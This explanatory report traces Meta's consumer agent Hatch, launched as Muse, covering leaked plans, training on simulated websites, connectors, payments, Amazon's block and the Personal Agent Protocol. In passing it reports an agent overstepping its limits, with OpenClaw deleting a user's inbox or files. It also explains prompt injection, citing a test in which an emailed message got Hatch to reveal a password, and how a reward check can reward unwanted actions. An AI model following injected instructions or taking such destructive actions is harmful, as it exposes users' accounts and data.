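# Hatch, Meta's consumer AI agent: the plans reported in August 2026 and what came of them

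## What Hatch was and what was known of it by August 2026

Hatch was the internal name for an AI agent that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was developing for consumers in 2026. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser or an email account, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Much of what outsiders knew about Hatch before its release came from one reporter, Jyoti Mann of the technology news site The Information. On 24 August 2026, Mann reported in *Meta Plans to Launch 'Hatch' AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks* that Meta would launch the agent "as soon as the next several weeks" and was aiming for October with a new AI model, code-named Watermelon.

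The Information based this on internal Meta documents it had reviewed. According to other outlets' accounts of its reporting, the agent would work with services such as DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Microsoft Outlook and have a customizable dashboard, and its most expensive subscription might cost $199.99 a month. Meta executives declined to comment on the documents. A day later, Channel Insider's *Meta Readies Hatch AI Agent With a Possible $200 Premium Tier* (2026) noted that Meta had not confirmed the product, its launch date or its price, and that none of the listed services had announced an integration.

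Some of these details were older than the August headlines suggested. The price dates from a report of 3 June, and the list of services from one of 5 May. In the May report, DoorDash and the others were websites that Meta had simulated to train and test the agent, which is far less than a partnership. Internal documents are decent evidence of what a company intends when they are written, but by late August some of this information was almost four months old, and Meta's plans could have changed.

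A second leak supported the claim that a launch was near. On 27 August Hugh Langley of Business Insider reported on a Meta memo about an agent with its own computer, which would keep working after the user closed the app and would connect to email, Instagram and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. The Next Web added the memo to its story, *Meta plans to launch its OpenClaw rival within weeks* (2026), and noted that this list of services differed from the earlier one and that Meta had confirmed neither. On 28 August the outlet had to clarify that Hatch was only a code name. There was already a company called Hatch, which sold software for managing sales leads and which Yelp had bought in January.

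### How an agent differs from a chatbot

If someone's dental appointment clashes with a meeting, a chatbot can write a polite email to the dental practice. The patient then has to paste it into a mail program, send it, wait for the answer, check the times offered against a calendar and write back.

An agent with access to the mailbox and the calendar can run the whole errand by working in a loop. It reads the request and the calendar entry, then chooses a tool by having the language model write a short command in a fixed format, such as one to send a given text to a given address. A program wrapped around the model executes the command and sends the email. The result comes back to the model as more text, and the model checks it against the errand. The email has gone out, but there is no new appointment yet, so the job is unfinished. When the practice replies offering Thursday at ten or Friday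 at four, the loop starts again. The model reads the reply, looks up both times, accepts the free one, moves the calendar entry and reads it back to check it.

Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explained the difference for the Associated Press with a smaller example. A chatbot helps to draft an email, whereas an agent can "theoretically" receive a colleague's message, work out what its user might want to say and send the answer by itself. The word "theoretically" is fair, because the agent could misread something at any step and nobody can recall an email once it has been sent.

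The loop also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This can work because the user's request and the contents of an incoming email both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. A message to the dental patient, for example, might contain an instruction to forward last month's mail to a stranger. According to Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter that summarized a later article by Mann, something similar happened when Hatch was being tested: Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, got the agent to reveal a password by emailing an account that it could read. A person familiar with the work said that this was before Meta added the safety layer that now makes the agent pause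 for approval.

One precaution is to run the agent in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that has its own files and programs and is separate from any others on the same hardware. The agent then cannot touch the files on its user's laptop. It can still do harm in any account the user has connected to it, so a virtual machine limits the damage from a prompt injection but does not prevent one.

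### OpenClaw

Accounts of Hatch nearly always explained it by comparison with OpenClaw, a free agent program that had become a craze among programmers at the start of the year. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project at his home in Austria. The first version, dated 25 November 2025, was called Warelay and did little more than send and answer messages on WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The program was then renamed Clawdis, Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026, according to a dated list that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) compiled from the project's records. By mid-February, Willison counted 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like.

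Reuters (2026) reported that its fans used it to keep up with their email, deal with insurers and check in for flights. In *Clankers with claws*, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (2026) wrote that it differed from a chatbot because the model had a machine, a long-term memory and reminders, and kept running between conversations. It could check its own email unprompted. Steinberger told Fortune (2026) of the "magic" he felt when agents solved problems he had never explicitly programmed them for, such as transcribing voice messages.

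OpenClaw was hard to install. The user has to type commands into a terminal window, pick a language model, supply passwords and access keys, and decide what the agent may access or change. Mann's May article, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’*, called OpenClaw "far too complicated for most non-technical users" and gave this as one reason for Meta to build an alternative. Granting the wrong permissions could also cause harm. Hansson ran his copy in a virtual machine, away from his personal data and logins, and remarked that other people were giving theirs full access to their computers despite repeated warnings. According to Gizmodo's headline, OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports instead that it deleted files from her Mac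 after she gave it access to her email. The story went viral, which was awkward for Meta because it was about to offer a similar agent to the public.

Steinberger and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the gap in the market in similar terms. In February Steinberger wrote on his blog that his next mission was "an agent that even my mum can use". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is working on AI agents* reported that, on an earnings call about ten weeks later, Zuckerberg called OpenClaw exciting but "pretty rough" to set up, and said of the agents available that "there aren't that many that I would want to give to my mother". Zuckerberg had approached Steinberger personally, according to Fortune, but Steinberger went to OpenAI.

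That move has caused lasting confusion about who owns OpenClaw. *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users*, one version of a Reuters story of 5 May, correctly calls it an open-source project that OpenAI supports. In another version, the reporter Juby Babu described it as "owned by OpenAI". OpenClaw announced in mid-2026 that it had become an American non-profit foundation and that its code would stay under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and change it. OpenAI still has close ties to the project. It employs Steinberger, who still makes OpenClaw's technical decisions, and has set up an internal team under him, Claw Labs, to work on improvements that both sides share. It is also a major donor to the foundation, though the University of Michigan gives more.

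Meta took the idea for Hatch from OpenClaw, along with a list of things to make easier, but it seems not to have built Hatch on OpenClaw's code. Mann's May article uses the word "inspired", the Financial Times called the product "similar", and Meta says in its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), that it built the agent "from the ground up". The phrase "consumer version of OpenClaw" might also suggest that Hatch was OpenClaw with a friendlier interface. The license would have allowed that, and Microsoft did build its agent Scout on OpenClaw's code.

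### From the first reports to a missed July launch

Zuckerberg himself outlined the project on that earnings call in late April 2026. He said Meta was building one agent to help people with the "diverse goals in their lives" and another for businesses, but gave no date for either.

Two more detailed reports appeared on 5 May. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that a group of Meta staff was already trying out a highly personalized assistant (summarized in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans Advanced ‘Agentic’ AI Assistant for Consumers*, 2026). The Information gave the agent's name as Hatch, but cautioned that it might change at launch. One of its sources said that Meta was training the agent "with the goal of internal testing by the end of June".

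That phrase could mean that testing was to start by the end of June or that it was to finish by then. Babu's Reuters story reported a goal of "completing" the tests by then, a word The Information's sentence did not use. Reuters may well have guessed right, because if the assistant in the Financial Times report was Hatch, testing was already under way in early May, and a deadline for starting it eight weeks later would have made no sense. But Reuters presented the two reports as separate items and did not say that they concerned the same software.

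The Information reported on Hatch again on 3 June, this time drawing on internal documents as well as insiders, and said Meta was considering a price of up to $200 a month. Citing that report, The Decoder, a German AI news site, wrote that Meta planned a "broader" US launch for July. It added that Hatch would schedule appointments, send emails and build small software tools that users described in plain language.

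In July, Meta released a more modest upgrade to its existing assistant, Meta AI, but not Hatch itself. The upgrade let Meta AI read a user's Gmail and Google Calendar, put together a daily update and help with research or a redecorating project. Axios (2026), reporting on 24 July, judged that the agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could handle a wider range of tasks and run for longer on their own.

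A month later, in August, Mann's report in The Information put the launch in the "next several weeks". Channel Insider and others narrowed this to late August or early September. August passed without a launch, so the looser phrase proved safer. *Inside Meta's Efforts*, published by The Information in early September, reported that preparations had come to focus on making the agent safe. The agent arrived between five and ten weeks later than the July plan.

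### Zuckerberg's essay on personal superintelligence

On 10 August, two weeks before the leak, Zuckerberg explained the purpose of such an agent in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of some 6,500 words about superintelligence, by which he means AI with abilities beyond those of human beings. He had used the phrase "personal superintelligence" a year earlier. *Personal Superintelligence* (Zuckerberg, 2025) presented the rest of the decade as decisive for whether the technology would empower individuals or replace "large swaths of society".

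The new essay explains the slogan in terms close to a product description. Zuckerberg writes that everyone will have an agent that understands their goals and works day and night on their health, career, finances, household and hobbies. People will reach it through any device, including Meta's glasses. He promises that no one else will be able to see what it handles, and compares this to the encryption of WhatsApp messages. There will be free versions for billions of people, and an auction will set the price for those who want more computing power. He says his own agent monitors his sleep, watches him exercise and comments on his training. At weekends it plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake and orders the ingredients.

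Zuckerberg also argues that the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone and let people check one another. People want incompatible things, he reasons, so a single superintelligence would have to rank some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win unjust cases, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. This example may be too favorable to his argument, because a courtroom has a judge and rules of procedure, and a good lawyer on one side offsets a good lawyer on the other. With a biological weapon, the attacker may need to succeed only once. Zuckerberg is more tentative about that risk, calling for "additional humility" because there are few historical precedents.

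Zuckerberg's plan would give everyone an agent, but the agents would run on Meta's computers. In its own announcement, OpenClaw's foundation objects to AI "locked in someone else's cloud" and promises an agent that runs on its owner's machine and that only its owner controls. By that standard, a personal agent from Meta is only partly personal. The practical counterargument is that most people will never set up OpenClaw, and they get no benefit from an agent they cannot install.

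Critics mostly objected to the baking. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, told Fortune that this was "a dystopian view of a human future", in which people delegate the things that others savor. In the article that quoted her, *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, Osmonbekov (2026) compared the essay with Meta's record. US regulators had opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how Meta and six other companies protected children who used chatbots as companions, and Meta makes its money from advertising, which makes it an odd choice to hold a family's sleep data. Osmonbekov also observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were aiming their agents mainly at office work. Meta's plan was distinctive for its interest in the home.

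The Information also tied Hatch to Zuckerberg's wish to earn money from Meta's very large spending on AI. Advertising brought in roughly 98% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

### The launch as Muse

On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, a new version of its language model. Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, said its improvements would be "really helpful" for personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). On 6 September, Shopifreaks was still telling its readers to expect Hatch in the coming weeks.

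Meta launched the agent two days later, on 8 September 2026, under the name Muse. People aged 18 and over in the United States could use it on the web, in an iPhone or Android app, or through WhatsApp messages. Muse is the same product as Hatch, although Meta's announcement doesn't mention that name. Axios called Muse Meta's "long-planned" agent and traced it to Zuckerberg's essay. Muse also has its own computer and can continue a task after the user closes the app, both features that Business Insider found in the August memo. Meta called Muse "a first step" toward personal superintelligence.

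Hatch became Muse, a name that can cause confusion because Meta also uses it for its models. Muse is the agent, with its tools, memory and virtual machine. It is built around Muse Spark, the language model that reads the input and chooses the actions.

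## How the agent works inside other companies' apps

Mann's report of 5 May named the five services in the August headlines: DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Microsoft Outlook. One person familiar with the project told The Information that Meta had built "sandboxed" web environments, sealed off from the live internet, where the agent could practise on simulations of real websites such as these five. The report gave the five as examples, which suggests that Meta had simulated other sites too.

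The evidence that each of the five services had a simulated site comes from one anonymous source. The evidence for planned connectors is much weaker. A connector is a link through which a user lets the agent read from or act in an outside service within set permissions. According to accounts of the August leak, Hatch would work with the five services, but this could mean either using connectors or opening their websites in a browser. Some of these accounts may have repeated the May list without mentioning that it described training.

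Within days of the first report, coverage had begun to blur simulated tests with planned integrations. Çelebi (2026), in *Meta builds OpenClaw-inspired assistant for Instagram*, wrote that the agent would integrate with third-party services, and in the next sentence that Meta had tested it on simulated versions of DoorDash, Reddit and Outlook. Both statements may be true, but a reader could easily take the three names as a list of coming integrations. Of the five, Outlook is the most likely to get a connector, because the memo obtained by Business Insider in August mentioned connecting the agent to email, though that could have meant Gmail.

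### Practising on copies of websites

Developers usually train an agent on a simulated site with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its successful behavior more likely. Meta may have varied the details, but the general method has four steps.

Each attempt starts with a task, such as ordering two vegetable curries to the home address for less than $45 on a copy of DoorDash. Software sets up the copy with the same restaurants, menus and prices each time, and an empty basket. The model then reads the page and chooses what to click or type, repeating this with each new page until it marks the task as finished or reaches the step limit.

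After the attempt, a checking program searches the copied site's database for exactly one order, with two vegetable curries, the right address and a total below $45. It does not use the model's own account of the attempt. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm uses these rewards to change the model. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each reward with the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures slightly less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. The builders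 therefore need a large supply of tasks that the model can do only some of the time.

It would be hard to do this on the real DoorDash. Every successful attempt would charge a card and send a courier to someone's door. A restaurant might also sell out of a dish between the first attempt and the eighth, which would make the results hard to compare. Meta also cannot check DoorDash's database to see what the agent ordered. On a copy, thousands of attempts can run at once without placing real orders. A copy of Outlook has the further advantage that the emails and their senders can be invented.

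But a copy is always simpler than the original. The live site may have a new layout, a pop-up offering a membership, or a login page that requires a code from the user's phone. It may also try to detect and stop automated visitors. The site's other users are even harder to simulate. On Etsy a seller may answer a question vaguely or two days late, and on Reddit a stranger may post a prompt injection. Builders can include such attacks in a copy, but only the ones they have thought of.

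The automatic check can also reward the wrong behavior. If it covers only the curries, the address and the price, an agent gets full marks even if it also signs the user up for a free trial that becomes a paid subscription a month later. Checking that nothing else in the account has changed would catch this particular mistake, but somebody has to write that check. Good results on copies are therefore a reason to try an agent on the live sites, but only weak evidence of how it will do there.

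### Connectors and the browser

In a real service, an agent can act through a connector or through a browser. Suppose Muse had a connector to Outlook. The user would sign in on Microsoft's own page and choose to let the agent read email but not send it. Microsoft would then issue a token, a long string of characters that the agent's software attaches to every request. The software could request all messages from the dental practice since Monday and receive them as labeled data. If the model tried to send an email anyway, Outlook would reject the request because the token would not cover sending.

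Meta lets people choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send messages on their behalf. According to Axios, they can also limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. For example, someone could give the agent access to their mailbox only for the week of a house move.

TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) describes Muse as having a browser, a file system and a terminal. The agent uses the browser more as a person would, and the user can watch it work. The model has to go through its loop of reading and acting at least once for every page.

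That makes the browser slower in most cases. A connector might need only one or two requests for the same errand, with no pictures to load and no menus to open. It is also usually more reliable, because the labels in the data stay the same when a designer moves a button. The San Francisco Museum of Modern Art's gift shop, the SFMOMA Museum Store, runs on Shopify's shop software. Its *Agent Instructions* recommend a direct interface over scripting the shop's pages, calling the interface "faster, more reliable". This is a seller's advice rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the reasons above.

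The browser's big advantage is that it lets the agent use sites Meta has no integration with, such as a small plumbing firm's booking page. AAIF, a foundation for open standards in AI agents, points out that an agent that needs a custom integration for every merchant will not reach much of the web. Each merchant has its own systems and rules, so someone has to build and maintain each integration.

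The two methods also differ in how much they depend on the other company. A connector exists only if the service offers one, and the service can withdraw it by refusing the token. With a browser, the agent can sign in as the user without the service's cooperation, and it can then normally do anything the user can do. The service may not know that it is dealing with a machine. This is convenient for Meta and its users, but some services object to it.

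### The services that Muse can use

According to Meta's launch announcement, people can choose which apps Muse connects to, but the announcement doesn't mention any of the five leaked services. It mentions WhatsApp as a place to talk to the agent and Instagram as a source of saved recipes. For payment, it names Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Support for Shopify's Shop Pay and the password manager 1Password was still to come.

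It is therefore unclear whether Muse has had a connector to DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp or Outlook, at launch or since. Without one, Muse could still try their websites in its browser, which may take a few minutes longer for someone ordering dinner. A connector would matter more to DoorDash, because DoorDash itself could then enforce the limits on what the agent does.

Etsy has shown some willingness to deal with agents in general. Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* lists it as a supporter of a standard that Google and Shopify developed for shopping agents, but that support is not an agreement with Meta. The clearest addition since the launch came in November, when Shopify's merchants began publishing information for agents under a standard that Meta had helped write.

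### A purchase from request to receipt

Suppose a user asks Muse for a desk lamp under $60 that will arrive by Friday. Muse opens shops in its browser, compares prices and delivery dates, picks a lamp and takes it to the checkout. It then reports the total with delivery, $54.20, in the chat and asks for approval.

Once the user agrees, how Muse pays depends on the shop. At businesses that accept Link, which Stripe says number more than a million, Muse can check out at once with the user's preferred payment method saved in the wallet. For other shops, Link issues what Stripe calls a single-use virtual card, limited to the approved purchase. It works like an ordinary card number in the shop's payment form, so the lamp shop needs no arrangement with Stripe or Meta. The shop charges the card, the confirmation page appears in the browser, and Muse can tell the user that the lamp is on its way.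 The shop sends its usual receipt.

Muse never sees the user's real card details in either case. If a thief later breaks into the shop's records, the virtual card number should be useless, because it was good for only one purchase. This doesn't stop the agent from choosing badly, though. If Muse has misread the description and the lamp has the wrong plug, the payment will still go through.

Link's purchase protections may help with some of these mistakes. Meta says Muse is the first agent they cover, and that eligible purchases get free cover for lost or damaged items, compensation for price drops, free returns and a return guarantee. The user could probably send the lamp back, but nothing on Meta's list obviously applies to a non-refundable flight booked for the wrong day.

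At launch, the arrangement was open only to consumers in the United States. It is not exclusive to Meta. Stripe had introduced its wallet for agents earlier in 2026 and had already announced it for two other agents, Grok Bot and Instinct. Stripe says Link has more than 300 million users worldwide, so many Muse users may already have had a card saved in Link before they started using an agent.

### The shopping tool planned for Instagram

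Besides Hatch, Mann's May report described a tool for shopping with an agent inside Instagram. According to longform.social, which summarized the reporting, Meta was aiming to release the tool in the fourth quarter of 2026, and people would be able to research and buy products without leaving their feed or Reels, Instagram's short videos. Çelebi described Instagram shopping as one of Hatch's functions, but The Information presented the shopping tool and Hatch as separate products.

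Hatch was supposed to work on other companies' sites, whereas the Instagram tool would keep the customer inside an app that Meta owns. Meta would not risk being blocked there, and it could more easily take part in the sale if it wanted a share of the money.

Meta has until the end of December to meet its target for the tool, and it is unclear whether it will. Shopifreaks' *Meta News & Updates* (2026), a list of headlines last updated on 25 October, includes a similar test in Messenger, of a Shopify checkout inside an agent. Muse itself has a useful feature that turns a recipe from a saved Instagram video into a grocery list, but this is not a way to shop in the app.

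### Companies that refuse agents

The most important refusal came from Amazon. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that the company had blocked Muse from shopping on its site by 20 September, twelve days after the launch. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse entirely, and MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) adds that Meta refused. People who then sent Muse to Amazon got an automatic message objecting to continued unauthorized access, according to Kitson (2026) in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*.

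Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. The security argument has some merit, because a customer's Amazon account usually contains a home address, years of orders and a saved card. An agent that has signed in can use that card, so the single-use number from Link offers no protection, although Muse should still ask before it buys anything. Product pages and reviews also contain a lot of text written by strangers, any of which could include a prompt injection.

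Amazon also has a commercial interest. Bishop describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship when an agent does the buying. Amazon sells advertising in its search results, and an agent told to find the cheapest suitable lamp may ignore those ads. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), it planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. If so, Amazon probably objected to outside agents in general more than to any particular flaw in Muse.

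Amazon had already taken a similar dispute to court. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser could shop for its users. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud, saying it did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and refused to stop when asked. On 9 March 2026 a court temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop these purchases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The order applied while the two sides argued over whether such tools are legal, so it did not settle that question for Perplexity or Meta.

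The main argument against Amazon's position is that Muse acts for a customer, like a friend or an assistant sent to a shop with a list. Most shops would not mind such a visitor, but they can see who has come in, and the visitor does not go to a thousand shops an hour. An agent that identified itself would answer the complaint about disclosure, but it would also be easier to block, which gives its maker a reason to disclose less.

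Resy, a restaurant booking service, threatens the customer rather than the agent's maker. Axios reported at Muse's launch that Resy had made clear it would delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. On its own website, Resy objects more narrowly to people who resell reservations without permission and to the bots that ordinary diners have to compete with. It supported a 2024 New York law against unauthorized resale, the first of its kind in the country. When it detects misuse, it deactivates accounts and cancels bookings.

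Resy also counts using automated tools to secure reservations among the behaviors for which it has deactivated accounts, even when the user, such as a Muse user booking a table for two, has no plan to resell. This is fair because a popular restaurant has a fixed number of tables. If half the city's diners have an agent that checks for cancellations every few seconds, the other half will have little chance of getting one. At such restaurants, Muse may save its user some time mainly by taking the table from someone without an agent.

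Other companies welcome the agents. Shopify has a clear motive, because it provides shop software and payments to many separate sellers and can earn money when an agent buys from any of them. One example of this approach is the museum shop's advice to agents, in which the shop also promises buyer-approved checkout and order tracking. Walmart, Amazon's largest rival in American retail, has joined Meta in writing common rules.

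### The Personal Agent Protocol

Those rules are the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", an open standard for how a person's agent deals with a company. Meta developed it with Sierra, a firm that builds customer-service agents for businesses. Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor used to be Facebook's chief technology officer.

The official site, Personal Agent Protocol, describes the current situation as "all or nothing": either a company blocks agents, or an agent logs in with all of its user's powers. Companies put effort into detecting agents, which try to avoid detection. The protocol is meant to offer options in between. For instance, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest has signed in, and accept a booking only with the guest's approval.

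The site gives the example of an invented shop, Manzanita Supply, and a customer whose new jacket is not warm enough. The customer's agent first fetches a small file, poppy.json, from a standard location on the shop's website. The file gives the shop's name, the server that handles sign-in, the permissions on offer and the address of the shop's own agent. The customer's agent then checks that the sign-in server also lists the shop's domain, which makes it harder for an impostor to pair a shop with a false login page. After that, the agent can ask about returns without an account.

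To see the order, the shop has to know who the customer is. The customer signs in on the shop's own page through OAuth, a common standard that lets a program act in an account without having the password. The customer then decides whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. The agent receives a short-lived token for a session that covers data requests, web pages and conversations with the shop's agent. In those conversations, each side has to disclose whether a person or an AI is speaking. The permission itself lasts until the customer or the shop cancels it.

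A company may also let the agent sign in with the customer's email address and password, so the protocol does not fully replace the older practice. The protocol also offers only broad permissions. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker of the project, described read-only or write access as "the whole menu for now" in the October draft. An agent given write access to return a jacket might therefore also be able to cancel another order. Muse's own settings can be narrower, but the customer then relies on Meta to enforce them.

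*Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page listing his posts, dates the announcement to 6 October and names six partners besides Sierra and Meta: Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Three days later, Sierra published a draft and announced 35 more design partners. There were more than a hundred by the release of version 1.0 on 13 November. Amazon, DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Microsoft were not among the companies named at the start.

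OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined by the day of the announcement either, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*, a short summary of a CNBC report. Taylor, who also chairs OpenAI, argued that companies using the protocol could tell automated visitors from human ones and follow what the agents were doing.

Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, noted that Stripe and Shopify were already using a rival protocol run by Visa. The two protocols may not compete directly, though. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (poppy.md, 2026) describes most of these standards as covering different parts of the same task, and a company can adopt several of them.

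| Standard | Main backers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) | Sierra and Meta | A customer's permission for an agent to act in an account |
| PACT | Decagon | The same problem of permission; launched on the same day |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa | Proof of an agent's identity |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify | Shopping, from the catalog to the checkout |
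| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI, Stripe and Meta | Purchases by an agent |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic, originally | Requests from an agent to a tool |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google, originally | Messages between agents |

Meta is involved in two of the seven, since Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* names it as one of the builders of that standard.

Mark Neely, an adviser on technology and AI governance in Sydney, approves of the design but doubts that an open standard will keep the market open. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) expects the money to go to whoever sets the default permissions, controls how agents find companies, or sees the sessions. He argues that most customers will accept the recommended defaults, which will in effect become the standard. A party that sees sessions at many businesses also learns patterns of demand that no single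 shop can see. For Muse's users, that party could be Meta, although Meta says it does not share their conversations or the data in their virtual machines with its advertising systems.

Neely also observes that a protocol can establish who has access without establishing who is responsible for a mistake. If an agent with permission to make changes cancels the wrong hotel room, the hotel has followed a valid instruction, but the guest never wanted the cancellation. A contract or a court would have to resolve the dispute.

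Adoption has been quick, at least as announced. Sierra said that version 1.0 of the protocol was on for everyone who uses Muse and enabled for every Shopify merchant. According to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), Muse now looks for the protocol first on every site it visits. But on 17 November, the files of three Shopify shops and of Mercury, a financial technology company, were still in version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for the new version could not have used them. Muse may be able to read both versions, and Shopify could correct its files centrally. Payments tied to a customer's signed approval were planned but not yet available, so an agent that found a product through the protocol would still need something like Link to pay for it.

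## The dashboard in the prototype and the message thread at launch

The August reports also mentioned a customizable dashboard. In early versions it held reusable "skills" such as a fitness tracker and a travel itinerary builder, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Meta Trials Consumer AI Agent for Everyday Online Tasks*. The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month* reported that Hatch was supposed to build such tools itself from its users' descriptions. Two people who asked for a fitness tracker could therefore get different ones.

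The word "skills" is slightly confusing here because in agent software it often means a file of written instructions that the model reads before a certain kind of task. An itinerary builder might need only such a file, but a fitness tracker needs a program because it has to store workouts. The dashboard may have included both. TestingCatalog's *Meta prepares Hatch Agent under waitlist and social media skills* (2026), which described traces of Hatch in Meta's code in May, listed image and video generation first among the planned tasks.

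### How a request becomes a small program

Meta has not explained in detail how Hatch built its tools, but agents that write software mostly work the same way. Suppose a runner asks for a page to log runs and see their weekly distance. The model writes the code for a web page with a box for the date, a box for the distance and a button to save them. It also writes code that stores each run as a row in a small database and adds up the distances since Monday.

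The software around the model saves this code on the agent's computer and runs it. The agent tests the page by entering an invented run of 5 kilometers and checking that the total comes to 5. If an error message appears instead, the software sends it to the model, which corrects the code and tries again. Once the page works, the agent deletes the invented run and adds the tracker to the dashboard.

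From then on, the tracker doesn't need the model. The runner enters 5 kilometers on Monday and 8 on Thursday, and ordinary code adds them to get 13. This uses very little computing power and gives the same answer every time, whereas a language model adding up runs from an old conversation might miss one.

The runner can change the tool by sending another message, for example to ask for a place to note how a sore knee felt. The model reads its earlier code, adds a box to the page and a column to the database, and leaves that column empty for the two old runs. Those runs survive because the program keeps its data apart from its code. A careless edit could still replace the database with an empty one, so the agent should copy it first. Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. If the weekly total starts on Sunday by mistake, it will still look plausible, and someone who can't read code will only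 find the error by adding up the runs by hand.

By April, Meta had part of what it needed for a dashboard. When Willison asked the Meta AI chat for a pelican on a bicycle, the model wrote code and the chat displayed it as a picture. He found that the chat could also display web pages written by the model. Meta would also have to keep the page and its data after the conversation ended.

### What Meta released

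Muse looks more like a contact in a phone. The user mostly sees a conversation in the Muse app or WhatsApp. Axios compared it to a text thread and reported that people can name their agent, create an avatar for it and customize how it communicates. Meta says Muse needs "no technical experience", according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*.

Meta supplies an avatar called Jolly, according to *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess* (Bode, 2026). In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) described it as a cross between a Teletubby (a character from toddlers' television) and a Labubu (a collectible toy monster). He replaced it with an orange cat named Lotus that types on a laptop while Muse works. A later Tom's Guide article is headlined *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*.

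The cat may matter more than it seems. Radochia argues that many people still find AI daunting, and that Muse puts them at ease by greeting them and showing them around instead of presenting a blank page. An empty dashboard might have been just as off-putting, since its owner would first have had to think of a tool to ask for. Bell (2026), who tested Muse for a few days, also reports in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* that there was very little to learn. Bode, who wrote that "mass surveillance has never been more adorable", thinks the cuteness disguises what the product is for.

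It is unclear whether any form of the dashboard survived. Meta doesn't mention one in its launch announcement, and Radochia's review describes no page of tools. Muse can still do some of what the tools were for. It sends Radochia a selection of news every couple of hours, which he calls his personal RSS feed, a reference to an older technology for following many websites in one place. Another reviewer had Muse produce a morning newsletter for the family, according to ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026), a summary of a review in Lenny's Newsletter.

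These results arrive as messages in a thread, which works well for things like headlines that people rarely need again, but less well for a year of running data. Muse has a terminal and a file system, so it could presumably write the tracker if asked, but the user would need a convenient place to open it.

The app does have a page for inspecting the agent's workings. *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), published by eesel, which sells AI agents to businesses, quotes a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News who found Muse's system files there. They included AGENTS.md, a type of text file that usually gives an agent its standing instructions. The user was not a fan of Meta but thought it was easier to see how Muse worked than how Claude or ChatGPT did. The app also shows a record of what the agent has done and plans to do.

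### Working and making suggestions unprompted

Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so closing the app doesn't stop it, but something has to start it when no one has sent a message. Agents such as OpenClaw use timers for this, and Muse presumably does too. At the set time, the software starts the model with the standing request, such as to look for old computers on eBay. The model searches, sends the results and stops until the next time.

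Meta says Muse comes back to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. In one of Meta's examples, Muse adjusts a training plan as the rest of the user's life changes. If a work trip appears in the calendar of someone training for a half marathon, Muse might suggest moving the long run from Saturday to Thursday.

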